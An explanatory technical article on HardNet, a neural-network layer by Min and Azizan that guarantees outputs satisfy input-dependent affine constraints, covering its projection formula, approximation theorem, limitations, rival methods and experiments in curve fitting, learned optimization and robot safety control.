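# HardNet: Navid Azizan and Youngjae Min's neural networks with guaranteed constraint satisfaction

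## Hard constraints and how to impose one on a neural network

HardNet is a method for building neural networks whose outputs always satisfy conditions the designer sets. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples or score well on some objective. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that every output satisfies the designer's conditions. HardNet guarantees this by adding one layer to the end of the network, the enforcement layer, which corrects any output that violates them.

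Youngjae Min and Navid Azizan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised HardNet. Azizan is an associate professor with posts in mechanical engineering and in the Institute for Data, Systems, and Society, and his lab works on reliable AI for high-stakes and safety-critical settings, according to his page, *Navid Azizan*. Min, the first author, is a graduate student in aeronautics and astronautics, and his page, *Youngjae Min*, lists Azizan as his advisor. Min's work is meant for systems such as smart grids and robots, according to the MIT School of Engineering's profile, *Youngjae Min*. The network's output has physical effects in such systems, and a single inadmissible output can be unsafe, as Oh, Min and colleagues (2026) note in *SOC-Net*, a later paper that Azizan co-wrote.

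Min and Azizan (2024) first described the method in *HardNet*, a preprint from October 2024 that they revised in October 2025. The paper was also part of a 2025 workshop on constrained optimization at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same group, still cited the preprint in April 2026, so a journal or full conference version does not seem to have appeared by then.

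### Rules that an output must keep

Suppose a network forecasts how many cars per hour will use each road at a junction, given the time of day, the weather and which lanes are open. The number of cars leaving the junction must equal the number entering. If 900 an hour enter, a forecast of 500 leaving to the north and 300 to the east is wrong, even if the network fits past data well. *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* (2026) gives this conservation of flow as an example of a rule HardNet can enforce. A second rule might be that no road carries more cars than its open lanes can take.

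A hard constraint is a condition that every output must satisfy. Training only encourages a soft constraint, through a penalty, so the trained network may still violate it. The lane rule is also an input-dependent constraint, because closing a lane changes which forecasts the rule permits. The feasible set for a given input is the set of forecasts that satisfy all the rules.

Both traffic rules are affine constraints, which means each one bounds a weighted sum of the outputs. In the conservation rule, the incoming roads have weight +1, the outgoing roads have weight −1, and the sum must be zero. The general form is b_l(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ b_u(x), where x is the input, y is the list of outputs and each row of A(x) holds the weights for one constraint. Setting the lower and upper bounds equal turns a constraint into an equality. Many engineering rules are not affine. For example, the friction limit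 on a robot's grip involves the length of a force vector, so Min and Azizan's formula does not cover it.

### Why a penalty gives no guarantee

Designers usually teach a network a rule by adding a penalty to the loss, the number that training reduces. The penalty grows with the violation. For the rule y ≤ 1, it could be λ·max(0, y − 1)², where λ sets how heavily violations count. Physics-informed neural networks use the same method to push their output towards satisfying a differential equation.

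One problem with a penalty is that training trades it off against fitting the data. If the target in the data is 2, the loss becomes (y − 2)² + λ·max(0, y − 1)², which is minimized at y = 1 + 1/(1 + λ). The output is then 1.1 with λ = 9 and 1.01 with λ = 99, and no finite λ brings it to 1. This is a toy case, but it fits Min and Azizan's general claim that soft methods often produce outputs that violate the constraints slightly, even on inputs that resemble the training data.

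Unfamiliar inputs are a worse problem for soft penalties, because training computes the penalty only at the inputs it samples. At other inputs, the output is whatever the trained parameters happen to produce. For example, if a traffic network's training never included a marathon closing half the lanes, it was never penalized for exceeding the capacity of the other half in that situation. Azizan (2025), in the abstract of the MIT talk *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks*, called soft penalties "insufficient, especially on out-of-distribution samples", which are inputs unlike the training data. *CAffNet*, a competing design from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, is motivated by the same problem.

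Penalties work for constraints of any shape, leave the network as expressive as before, and add no computation after training. But they don't guarantee that the network's outputs will satisfy the constraints.

### Correcting one violated inequality

When the constraint is a single affine inequality, a short formula guarantees that the output satisfies it. The inequality has the form a·y ≤ b, where a·y is the weighted sum a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + …, and f denotes the network's raw output. The feasible set lies on one side of a flat boundary, which is a line for two outputs and a plane for three. The vector a is perpendicular to this boundary and points out of the feasible set.

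If a·f exceeds b, the shortest way back runs directly against a. So try y = f − t·a and choose t so that the new point lands on the boundary. That requires a·f − t|a|² = b, which gives t = (a·f − b)/|a|². If f already keeps the rule, it should stay where it is. One line covers both cases:

y = f − (a/|a|²) · max(0, a·f − b)

In words: take the amount of the violation, multiply it by a/|a|², and subtract the result from the output.

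The correction is an orthogonal projection, meaning that it moves f to the nearest feasible point. Reaching any feasible point requires lowering the weighted sum by at least the violation, a·f − b. A step of length d can change that sum by at most |a|·d, so the step must be at least (a·f − b)/|a| long, which is exactly the length of the formula's step.

Min and Azizan illustrate it with a network that has two outputs, the first of which must be at least x times the second. In the standard form, a = (−1, x) and b = 0. If the raw output at x = 1 is (3, 5), then a·f = −3 + 5 = 2, which violates the rule by 2. Since |a|² is also 2, the formula subtracts (−1, 1), giving (4, 4), which just satisfies the rule. The same raw output would need no correction at x = 0, where the rule only requires the first output to be nonnegative. At x = 2, it would move to (4.4, 2.2). The same formula works for every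 input because a and b can change with x.

The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, is a standard component of neural networks. It has a derivative everywhere except at the kink where the violation reaches zero, so training can pass gradients, which determine how to adjust each parameter, back through the correction. Engineers can then train the network with the correction in place, which is called end-to-end training, and the parameters adapt to the corrected output.

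Min and Azizan credit this formula to earlier work in control. Kolter and Manek used it in 2019 to learn models of physical systems that are guaranteed to be stable. Donti and colleagues applied it to controllers in 2021, and Min, Azizan and Spencer Richards did the same in 2023. It is still useful when there is only one inequality to satisfy. *Stable and Interpretable Multi-Mode Rheological Universal Differential Equations (mmRUDEs)* (2026), a study of how complex materials deform and flow, uses it to keep a learned model within a thermodynamic limit.

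### Why several inequalities are harder

Applying the formula to each violated rule in turn may never satisfy all the rules at once. Take the rules y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 and y₁ ≥ 1, and a raw output of (1, 3), which satisfies the second rule but breaks the first by 2. The formula moves it to (0, 2), which satisfies the first rule but breaks the second. Correcting for the second rule gives (1, 2), which breaks the first again, now by 1. The next two rounds end at (1, 1.5) and (1, 1.25). Each round halves the violation, so the output approaches the nearest feasible point, (1, 1), but never reaches it.

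This is easy on paper because we know that both rules bind at the answer. In general, the nearest point may lie on one boundary, on several at once or, if the output already satisfies the constraints, on none. Each combination of binding rules has its own formula, but n inequalities allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and finding the right one is hard. So the nearest point generally has no single formula, and the computer has to solve a small optimization problem to find the z closest to f that satisfies every constraint. It must do this for every sample, and again during training each time the parameters change.

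The extra computation is not always prohibitive. Existing software can place an optimization solver inside a network and differentiate through its solution. In *Pinet*, Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2026) find the nearest feasible point by operator splitting, an iterative method that breaks a hard projection into easier ones. They report reaching modest accuracy faster than traditional solvers, and much faster when solving many problems at once. But Oh and colleagues object that the outputs of such schemes are feasible only once the iteration has converged. If it is stopped early, as a controller with a deadline might have to do, the output may still violate a constraint. HardNet instead uses a formula to compute a feasible point, which need not be the nearest one.

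### The worry about expressive power

It is easy to guarantee that a network satisfies a constraint if nothing else matters. For example, if the output must stay below 1, a network that always outputs 0 satisfies the constraint but is useless. Real designs are less crude, but a layer that forces outputs into the feasible set might also prevent the network from representing some functions that satisfy the constraint, and the designer might never find out which ones.

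The standard way to make this precise is universal approximation. A family of networks is a universal approximator for a class of functions if, for every function in the class and every tolerance ε > 0, some network in the family differs from the function by at most ε. A classical theorem shows that networks with a single hidden layer have this property for continuous functions on a closed and bounded set of inputs, provided that the layer can be as wide as necessary and its activation function, the nonlinear step each unit applies, is not a polynomial. Deep ReLU networks have it for functions with a finite Lᵖ norm, which need not be continuous, exactly when their width is at least the number of outputs and at least one more than the number of inputs.

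These theorems do not cover constraints, and a network that closely approximates the ideal function can still violate them. Suppose the constraint is y ≤ 0 and the ideal function equals 0 over some range of inputs. A network within 0.001 of the ideal function can output 0.001 throughout that range, violating the constraint at every point. The risk is greatest where the correct output lies on the boundary of what is permitted, as it often does in optimization problems.

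Min and Azizan ask, "Can we enforce hard constraints on neural networks without losing their expressive power?" For the answer to be yes, every corrected network must satisfy the constraints at every input, and the corrected networks as a class must be able to come arbitrarily close to any function that satisfies the constraints. For the one-inequality formula, the algebra already showed that the constraints hold. Min and Azizan write that there was no theoretical account of its expressive power, even though the formula had worked well in practice.

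*Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, presents another method aimed at the same two properties. It trains one network for accuracy and another for safety, then outputs a weighted average of their predictions. When the accurate network's prediction violates a constraint, shifting weight to the safe network brings the average back into the feasible set. The method also has a universal approximation proof, but it requires building a second network.

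### What earlier methods lacked

Standard functions can impose some hard constraints. A sigmoid, which is an S-shaped function, keeps an output between two fixed bounds, and a softmax layer makes the outputs positive and sum to 1. Constraints that a designer writes for a specific problem are harder to impose, especially if they change with the input.

RAYEN, which Tordesillas, How and Hutter introduced in 2023, starts from a point inside the feasible set. The network outputs a direction and a distance to move from that point, and RAYEN shortens the move if it would cross the boundary. The method handles linear constraints and several kinds of nonlinear ones. But if the feasible set changes with the input, it needs a new interior point for every input, so Min and Azizan class it as a method for fixed constraints.

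DC3, by Donti, Rolnick and Kolter (2021), accepts input-dependent constraints, including nonlinear ones. The network predicts some of the outputs, and the equalities determine the rest. A series of small gradient steps then reduces any inequality violations while keeping the equalities satisfied. The procedure is not guaranteed in general to end inside the feasible set. Even for linear constraints, the guarantee holds only in the limit of many steps, and the result depends on the number and size of steps the designer chooses. Computing some outputs from the others can also fail. Min and Azizan give the example x·y₁ + (x − 1)·y₂ = 1. The equation does not determine y₁ at x = 0 or y₂ at x = 1, so neither output can be computed from the other for every input.

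Equality constraints alone are easier to handle because they always bind, so there is no need to search for which constraints bind. KKT-hPINN (2024) uses a formula to project onto input-dependent affine equalities, but it cannot handle inequalities. *DiffSlack* (2026), a paper on nonlinear inequalities, describes the same limitation and credits HardNet with handling equalities and inequalities together.

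Min and Azizan say that HardNet is, to the best of their knowledge, the first method to enforce more than one input-dependent inequality with an efficient forward pass (the computation from input to output). That claim is best read narrowly, because *DiffSlack* lists LOOP-LC, a method absent from Min and Azizan's comparison table, which satisfies linear equalities and inequalities without iterating if an interior point is available. HardNet doesn't need an interior point, but its constraints must be compatible with one another and their rows of weights must be linearly independent, so there can be no more rows than outputs.

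## The HardNet layer and the proof that it keeps expressive power

HardNet-Aff, the main version of the method, corrects all violated affine constraints in a single step. It extends the one-inequality formula to a whole list of constraints b_l(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ b_u(x). If f is the network's raw output, the corrected output is

P(f) = f + A⁺ (ReLU(b_l − Af) − ReLU(Af − b_u))

At the current input, A holds the constraints' weights, and b_l and b_u hold their lower and upper bounds. Af lists the weighted sums that the constraints bound. ReLU(b_l − Af) lists how far each sum falls below its lower bound, and ReLU(Af − b_u) lists how far each sum exceeds its upper bound. Both lists have a zero wherever the bound is met. Subtracting the second list from the first gives the change that each sum needs. The matrix A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹, the pseudoinverse of A, converts these changes into a change in the outputs.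 (Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped.) If a constraint has only one bound, the designer sets the other to plus or minus infinity.

Multiplying the formula by A shows that it works. Since AA⁺ = AAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ is the identity matrix, A⁺ disappears:

A P(f) = Af + ReLU(b_l − Af) − ReLU(Af − b_u)

If a row's sum is below the lower bound, the formula adds exactly the shortfall, bringing the sum to b_l. If it is above the upper bound, the formula subtracts the excess, bringing the sum to b_u. Otherwise both corrections are zero and the sum stays the same. Fixing one constraint therefore never breaks another, as could happen when correcting them in turn.

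### Parallel and orthogonal projection

With the constraints y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, the raw output (2, −3) violates the first by 1 and satisfies the second, because its sum is −1. The rows of A are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the rows of A⁺ are (1, 0) and (−1, 1). The formula multiplies A⁺ by the vector of violations, (1, 0), and subtracts the result, (1, −1), from the raw output. This gives (1, −2), which satisfies both constraints and still sums to −1.

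The nearest feasible point is (1, −3), one unit away, whereas HardNet moved the output by about 1.41. Moving to (1, −3) would have lowered the sum to −2, which the constraints allow, but the formula keeps every satisfied sum fixed. Min and Azizan call this a parallel projection because the output moves parallel to the boundary of each satisfied constraint. It is the shortest move that brings the violated sums to their bounds without changing the others. An orthogonal projection may change the other sums too, so it never moves the output farther than the parallel projection does, but computing it requires finding which constraints will bind at the end. The two projections give the same point if the rows of A are perpendicular to each other, as with a separate limit on each output.

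They can also differ greatly. If the second constraint is instead y₁ + 0.01y₂ ≤ 2, its boundary is almost parallel to that of y₁ ≤ 1. The raw output (2, −3) satisfies this new constraint, with y₁ + 0.01y₂ = 1.97. To lower y₁ to 1 while keeping that sum at 1.97, HardNet has to raise y₂ from −3 to 97. It moves the output by about 100 to correct a violation of 1, even though the feasible point (1, −3) is only one unit away. The output (1, 97) satisfies both constraints but may be useless. End-to-end training discourages such outputs because the loss is computed on the corrected output, but only at inputs like those in the training data.

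### The approximation theorem

Min and Azizan's theorem concerns any class of functions that the raw networks can approximate. It states that the corrected networks can approximate every function in that class that satisfies the constraints. The proof starts by comparing the errors before and after correction at a single input. Let t be the target output, which satisfies the constraints. The formula adds two corrections to f, so by the triangle inequality

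‖t − P(f)‖ ≤ ‖t − f‖ + ‖A⁺ ReLU(b_l − Af)‖ + ‖A⁺ ReLU(Af − b_u)‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector.

The main step is to show that a raw output close to a feasible target cannot violate the constraints by much. Split the shortfall into two parts:

b_l − Af = (b_l − At) + A(t − f)

The part in the first bracket is never positive, because t satisfies the constraints. Any shortfall must therefore come from A(t − f), and its length is at most ‖A‖‖t − f‖, where ‖A‖ is the most by which A can stretch a vector. Multiplying by A⁺ stretches it by at most another ‖A⁺‖. The same reasoning applies to the excess over the upper bounds, and adding everything up gives

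‖t − P(f)‖ ≤ (1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖) ‖t − f‖

The factor in brackets limits how much the layer can magnify an error. It is about 6.2 for the constraints y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, and about 401 for the nearly parallel pair. If the target in the nearly parallel case is (1, −3), the raw error is 1 and the corrected error is 100, so the large factor is no artifact of the proof. (The 2 is generous, though. No sum can be below its lower bound and above its upper bound at once, so a 1 would do.)

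The proof then needs a single factor that works for every input. Min and Azizan assume that the set of inputs is compact, meaning closed and bounded, and that A(x) changes continuously with x. Since the rows of A(x) are independent at every input, A⁺ also changes continuously, so the factor has a maximum, K. For example, if the second row is (1, x) and x runs from 0.01 to 1, K is about 401. The factor grows without limit as x approaches 0, where the two rows are identical.

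The classical theorems guarantee that some raw network is within ε/K of the target everywhere, which puts the corrected network within ε of it. If error is measured by the largest error in any single output instead of by the length of the error vector, the raw network has to be more accurate by a further factor of √n, where n is the number of outputs. Integrating the same inequality over the inputs extends the result to functions with a finite Lᵖ norm. Deep ReLU networks therefore need no more width with the layer than without it.

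The theorem proves only that a suitable network exists. It doesn't bound the network's size, and a raw network that has to be 401 times as accurate as the final one may need to be much larger. It also doesn't show that training will find the right parameters, or that a network trained on limited data will be accurate on new inputs. The guarantee that outputs satisfy the constraints is much stronger, because it holds for any parameters, even before training starts.

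### HardNet-Cvx

For constraints that are not affine, Min and Azizan propose HardNet-Cvx. It requires the feasible set to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two feasible points stays inside the set. The friction limit on a robot's grip is one such constraint. HardNet-Cvx outputs the feasible point nearest to f, called the orthogonal projection, which generally has to be computed by a solver. Min and Azizan describe HardNet-Cvx as a conceptual framework and note that others had already suggested or tried the idea. *HardNet++*, by Goertzen and colleagues, addresses nonlinear constraints more broadly.

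The approximation proof is simpler here because an orthogonal projection onto a convex set never moves a point further from a feasible target. Suppose f is infeasible and p is the nearest feasible point, and consider the plane through p perpendicular to the line from f to p. By convexity, the whole feasible set, including the target t, lies on the opposite side of this plane from f. The triangle joining f, p and t therefore has an angle of at least 90 degrees at p, so the side from f to t is the longest. This means the corrected error is at most the raw error, so the factor K becomes 1. The proof doesn't require independent rows or a continuous A, and it works even when two boundaries are nearly parallel.

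*ShardNet* (2026) builds on HardNet-Cvx to train controllers with non-convex constraints. Each time the network produces an output, the layer in that design solves a quadratic program, which is an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and affine constraints.

### When the HardNet-Aff formula applies

The formula needs A(x) to have linearly independent rows because AAᵀ has no inverse if one row is a linear combination of the others. When the rows are independent, the weighted sums in the constraints can take any combination of values. The other condition, that every input has a feasible output, therefore holds as long as no lower bound exceeds its upper bound.

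HardNet allows at most one row per output. Each row can have a lower and an upper bound, so n outputs can have up to 2n inequalities, but the two inequalities in each row must share the same weights. Even compatible rules can exceed this limit. In the traffic example, a capacity limit on every road takes one row per output, so adding the conservation rule makes one row too many. The same happens with an investment portfolio whose shares must sum to 1 and where each asset has a cap.

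Min and Azizan also describe a variant that treats equalities separately. The network predicts only some of the outputs, the formula corrects those to satisfy the inequalities, and the equalities determine the rest. This makes the network smaller, but the total number of constraint rows still can't exceed the number of outputs. The equalities must also determine the same subset of outputs at every input, which is the difficulty Min and Azizan pointed out in DC3.

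### When gradients vanish

The layer can also block training. Suppose a network with two outputs violates two constraints. HardNet moves the output to the corner where the two boundaries meet, and a small change in the raw output still leads to that corner. The loss doesn't change, so the gradient is zero.

In general, training passes a gradient back to the raw output by multiplying it by the matrix I − A⁺VA, where I is the identity and V is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each violated constraint and a 0 for each satisfied one. The product is zero whenever the gradient of the loss at the corrected output is a combination of the violated constraints' rows in A. This can happen with a single constraint. Min and Azizan trained a small network on one example with the target (−0.5, 0.5). The network had two outputs, and the second could not exceed 0.9, so the target satisfied the constraint. The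 raw output started above the limit. The corrected output slid along the boundary until it was directly above the target, at (−0.5, 0.9). It stopped there, 0.4 from the target, because the only remaining improvement was straight down, perpendicular to the boundary.

Min and Azizan reply that such cases are rare because training uses batches of examples, and an example with a zero gradient can still benefit from updates caused by the others. When they added a second example to the small test, the network reached both targets. Raising the learning rate tenfold also freed the network when it had only the one example. They also suggest a warm start, in which the network trains for the first few epochs (passes through the data) without the layer but with a penalty for violations, so that most raw outputs are feasible when the layer is turned on. In their main experiments, they used a warm start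 only for learned optimization, for 100 epochs. Their reply is plausible, but a test with two examples and one small network is weak evidence that the problem is rare.

In *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, Schneider and Kuhn (2026) argue that the problem affects any layer that moves violating outputs onto the boundary, including orthogonal projection. Such a layer sends many raw outputs to the same point, so they all get the same loss in training. Their layer instead pulls every raw output towards a chosen point inside the feasible set, just far enough to end strictly inside, so different raw outputs always give different corrected ones. But the corrected output can approach but never reach the boundary, where the best answer often lies, and input-dependent constraints cause the same difficulty as in RAYEN.

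Schneider and Kuhn compared their method with HardNet on a portfolio of 11 assets, none of which could exceed 25% of the total. HardNet's Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its variability, was 0.46, compared with 0.44 for orthogonal projection and 0.70 for their method. HardNet's result varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.21. In a second test, assigning ride-sharing vehicles to 150 zones, HardNet and their method both served 84% of demand, while orthogonal projection served 72%. HardNet took 13.6 milliseconds per evaluation and their method took 0.9. Both problems have one constraint row too many for HardNet, so Schneider and Kuhn had to adapt it and add a separate feasibility correction. The results therefore provide little evidence about how often gradients vanish when HardNet's conditions hold.

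### CAffNet: any number of affine constraints

*CAffNet* removes the limit on the number of rows by trying many small sets of constraints. If the raw output is feasible, CAffNet keeps it. Otherwise, for each subset with no more constraints than outputs, it moves the raw output to a point where all the constraints in the subset are exactly at their bounds. It discards every candidate that violates any constraint in the full list and outputs the remaining one closest to the raw output. At least one candidate always remains, because every nonempty feasible set of this kind has a corner, edge or face that contains all the points where the constraints in one of these subsets are exactly at their bounds.

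A second network moves each candidate further within its edge or face. This move doesn't affect the constraints in the subset, so training can use it to choose a better point than the nearest one. CAffNet also has a universal approximation theorem, which requires the bounds as well as the weights to change continuously with the input. The output can still jump when two candidates are equally close.

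CAffNet's designers compared it with HardNet in three tests. In one, networks learned to solve optimization problems with five outputs, five inequalities and three equalities. HardNet violated almost every equality, by up to 0.014, and 1.8% of the inequalities. CAffNet violated no constraints, and its average objective was −0.343, slightly better than HardNet's −0.318 (lower is better). A conventional solver reached −0.349. In another test, a simulated robot had to avoid three obstacles. HardNet violated 2.6% of the constraints and hit obstacles. CAffNet violated none, but its value on the training objective was almost twice HardNet's (again, lower is better).

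These violations do not contradict Min and Azizan's guarantee, because all three tests deliberately use more constraints than outputs. In the remaining test, which fits a function with one output, HardNet had violations of up to 0.0033 when given four separate bounds. A designer could easily merge these bounds into one row by keeping the tightest lower and upper bound at each input, and HardNet would then satisfy all four exactly.

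CAffNet's weakness is how much computation it needs. The optimization problem amounts to 11 one-sided constraints, which gives 1,023 subsets to try. CAffNet took 1.3 seconds to solve 1,000 problems, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for HardNet and 26 seconds for the conventional solver. A lighter version considers only single constraints and subsets of the largest size, which leaves 473 subsets and cuts the time to 0.7 seconds. Neither version would be practical for the problem Min and Azizan used in their tests, which has 100 outputs, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities. Even the lighter version would have to try about 10⁴⁰ subsets, while HardNet needs one formula with a 100-by-100 matrix.

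### Πnet: a faster orthogonal projection

Πnet, the operator-splitting method of Grontas and colleagues, doesn't require the constraint rows to be independent. It adds a new variable for each inequality's weighted sum, which splits the constraints into two groups that are each easy to project onto. One contains the equalities, including those that define the new variables, and the other contains simple upper and lower limits. The algorithm alternates between projecting onto each group and combines the results until they match. Πnet also handles several kinds of non-affine convex constraint, including the friction limit.

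During training, Πnet uses the implicit function theorem to compute the gradient from the equation that the final answer satisfies, so it doesn't need to store every iteration. Because the number of iterations is fixed in advance, the output satisfies the inequalities only approximately, though it satisfies the equalities exactly, up to rounding. Grontas and colleagues count a solution as acceptable if no constraint is violated by more than 0.001 and the objective is within 5% of the best value. Almost all of Πnet's solutions met this standard, including those for problems with 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints. A single problem of that size took 6 milliseconds, compared with about 10 seconds for a conventional solver.

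Grontas and colleagues did not test Πnet against HardNet-Aff. Their closest comparison is with cvxpylayers, one of the solvers Min and Azizan suggest for HardNet-Cvx. On problems with 100 variables, Πnet and cvxpylayers gave solutions of nearly equal quality. Training took about 10 minutes with cvxpylayers, compared with 28 seconds for Πnet on an ordinary processor and 4 seconds on a graphics processor. A batch of 1,024 problems took 2.6 seconds with cvxpylayers and 0.1 seconds with Πnet on an ordinary processor. Πnet is therefore a fairly fast option for designers who need the nearest point, or who have too many constraints for HardNet-Aff, if they can tolerate small violations of the inequalities.

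## Tests in function fitting, learned optimization and safe control

Min and Azizan tested HardNet-Aff on a curve-fitting problem, a family of optimization problems and a simulated robot. In each test they compared it with a plain network, a network trained with a soft penalty, and DC3, which reduces constraint violations with repeated gradient steps. All the networks had three layers and 200 units per hidden layer, and the results are averages over five runs.

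### Function fitting

The first task is to learn a curve with one output and one input, x, between −2 and 2. The curve has four pieces, each with either an upper or a lower bound. When x is above 1, for example, the output must not exceed 4.5(1 − x) + 3. Only one bound applies at any x, so a single input-dependent constraint covers all four, with a weight that switches between +1 and −1.

The 50 training points had inputs between −1.2 and 1.2, which left 40% of the range without data. In a second version, the training points covered the whole range. The table gives the mean squared error over the whole range for both versions.

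| Method | Error, data in the middle only | Largest violation | Error, data everywhere | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.85 | 3.16 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Soft penalty | 2.36 | 3.70 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| HardNet | 0.16 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

With data only in the middle, HardNet was far more accurate than the other methods, and the soft penalty did worse than no penalty. But HardNet's advantage depends on how close the bounds are to the true curve. Where data are missing, the gap between the bound and the curve is at most 0.5 on the right and 1.25 on the left. A function that matched the curve exactly between −1.2 and 1.2 and followed the bound elsewhere would have an error of 0.16, the same as HardNet's. So HardNet probably got nearly all its information about the regions without data from the constraint.

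When the data covered the whole range, HardNet's error was slightly higher than the plain network's, but HardNet was still the only method without violations. Min and Azizan also tried a harder curve with bounds on both sides and only ten training points, spread at random over the range. HardNet's error was 0.15 and the plain network's was 0.14. HardNet's results varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 0.04 for the plain network and 0.10 for DC3.

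### Learned optimization

Some organizations have to solve nearly the same optimization problem repeatedly, as a grid operator does when demand changes. Conventional solvers are often too slow for this, so Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, in *DC3*, wanted to use neural networks as fast approximate solvers. Such a network, called a learned optimization solver, takes the numbers that define a problem and outputs a solution directly.

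Min and Azizan used a type of problem from the DC3 work: choose y to minimize ½yᵀQy + pᵀsin(y), subject to Ay ≤ b and Cy = x. Here y has 100 entries, and there are 50 inequalities and 50 equalities. The sine makes the problem nonconvex, so it can have several local minima. Only x changes from one problem to the next. Training doesn't require solved examples, because the loss is the objective averaged over 10,000 random values of x.

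| Method | Objective (lower is better) | Largest equality violation | Time on the test set | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT (conventional solver) | −14.28 | 0 | 1,182 ms | none |
| Plain network | −27.43 | 15.1 | 0.3 ms | 78 s |
| Soft penalty | −13.13 | 0.4 | 0.4 ms | 78 s |
| DC3 | −12.57 | 0 | 9.6 ms | 3,607 s |
| HardNet | −14.10 | 0 | 6.7 ms | 1,344 s |

The plain network's objective is so low because its outputs don't satisfy the constraints. The soft penalty removed the inequality violations but left all 50 equalities slightly violated. DC3 and HardNet both satisfied every constraint, so this test doesn't show that HardNet has an advantage over DC3 in feasibility. HardNet did find better solutions, with an objective 1.3% worse than IPOPT's, while DC3's was 12% worse. It also trained in 22 minutes, compared with an hour for DC3.

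HardNet was about 177 times as fast as IPOPT, excluding training time. At these speeds, the network would have to process more than 1,100 test sets to make up for the time spent training it. The weights in A and C are the same in every problem, so the pseudoinverse can be computed once and reused. If the weights changed with the input, each problem would need a new pseudoinverse, and the test may understate the time that would take.

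The 100 constraints are the most that HardNet allows for 100 outputs, and HardNet trained with a warm start here.

### Control barrier functions

In the third test, the network controls a robot that must not hit obstacles. Safety depends on where the robot goes, but the network outputs only control inputs, such as accelerations. A control barrier function turns the requirement to stay in the safe region into a constraint on those inputs.

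Suppose a car is driving towards a wall and the controller sets its speed, u, directly. Let h be the distance to the wall, so the car is safe as long as h isn't negative. A rule that only applied at the wall would come too late. The barrier condition instead limits how fast h may fall at every distance:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The designer chooses the positive constant α. Since h falls at the rate u, the condition becomes u ≤ αh. If α is 1 per second, the car may drive at up to 10 metres per second when it is 10 metres away, but only 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre away. Even at the highest permitted speed, the distance shrinks as h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

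The same reasoning works for any system whose state x changes at the rate F(x) + G(x)u, where u is now a list of control inputs. By the chain rule, h changes at the rate ∇h(x)·F(x) + ∇h(x)·G(x)u, where ∇h(x) lists how quickly h changes with each part of the state. The barrier condition is therefore

∇h(x)·G(x) u ≥ −αh(x) − ∇h(x)·F(x)

At any given state, everything in the condition except u is a known number, so it is an affine constraint on u whose coefficients depend on the state. This is the form HardNet needs. Each obstacle adds one such constraint.

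A real car's controller sets its acceleration, a, rather than its speed. The distance then falls at the current speed, v, whatever a is at that instant, so a has zero weight in the constraint, which therefore can't restrict it. A higher-order barrier function fixes this by combining the distance, d, with its rate of change. For the car, this could be h = κd − v, where κ is another positive constant. Keeping h nonnegative keeps v from exceeding κd, and the rate of change of h does depend on a. With α and κ both equal to 1, the barrier condition becomes a ≤ d − 2v. At 4 metres per second, the car may still accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared when the wall is 10 metres away, but it has to brake at 3 metres per second squared or more when the wall is 5 metres away.

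### The robot and two obstacles

Min and Azizan model the robot as a unicycle that drives forward and turns, with linear and angular acceleration as its two control inputs. There are two elliptical obstacles, each with a higher-order barrier function. The cost mainly penalizes distance from a target point, with small penalties for speed and control effort.

All the methods start from an existing controller that ignores the obstacles. The standard safety filter, CBF-QP, requires no training and solves a quadratic program at every step to find the safe control input closest to the existing controller's output. The neural networks learn an adjustment to the existing controller and are trained to reduce the total cost of simulated runs from 1,000 random starting points.

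| Method | Cost | Largest violation | Computing time | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF-QP | 948 | 0 | 579 ms | none |
| Plain network | 422 | 157.6 | 0.2 ms | 256 min |
| Soft penalty | 480 | 6.9 | 0.2 ms | 255 min |
| DC3 | 480 | 6.9 | 15.7 ms | 638 min |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.7 ms | 370 min |

Only HardNet and CBF-QP had no violations, and HardNet's cost was 45% lower than CBF-QP's. CBF-QP corrects each action separately, whereas HardNet's training takes the whole path into account. The soft penalty and DC3 violated the constraints, and HardNet's cost was 8% higher than theirs. In the example run that Min and Azizan plotted, those two methods still appear to avoid both obstacles. The barrier condition is stricter than avoiding a collision, so a method can violate it without hitting an obstacle, just as the car could break its speed limit near the wall without hitting it.

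The safety guarantee also depends on several assumptions outside the network. F and G appear in the constraint, so the designer must know how the system moves. If the real robot brakes less sharply than the model predicts, an output can satisfy the constraint and still lead to a collision. This problem can't show up in the simulation, which uses the same equations as the constraint.

The designer also needs a valid barrier function, meaning one for which there is always a control input that satisfies the condition. Finding one for a general nonlinear system is itself a hard problem, as He, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *State-Action Control Barrier Functions*.

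The barrier argument also assumes that the controller reacts continuously, but the simulated controller acted every 0.02 seconds. In the simpler car example, a car that sets its speed to the limit and holds it for 0.02 seconds safely covers 2% of the remaining distance, but it would hit the wall if it held that speed for two seconds.

HardNet's own conditions are also restrictive in this test. The two constraints must have linearly independent weights, but with two round obstacles the weights are parallel whenever the robot's reference point, which is slightly offset from its position, lies on the line through their centres. A robot that drives between the obstacles has to cross that line. The formula is undefined on the line, and close to it, correcting a violation can require a very large acceleration. Any real motor would limit the robot's acceleration, but the test does not. With only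 two control inputs, HardNet cannot add such limits or a third obstacle to the two existing constraints.

### Tests and uses by other researchers

There is little independent evidence on these results. The comparisons by *CAffNet*'s designers and by Schneider and Kuhn all fall outside HardNet's conditions, so they don't test Min and Azizan's results.

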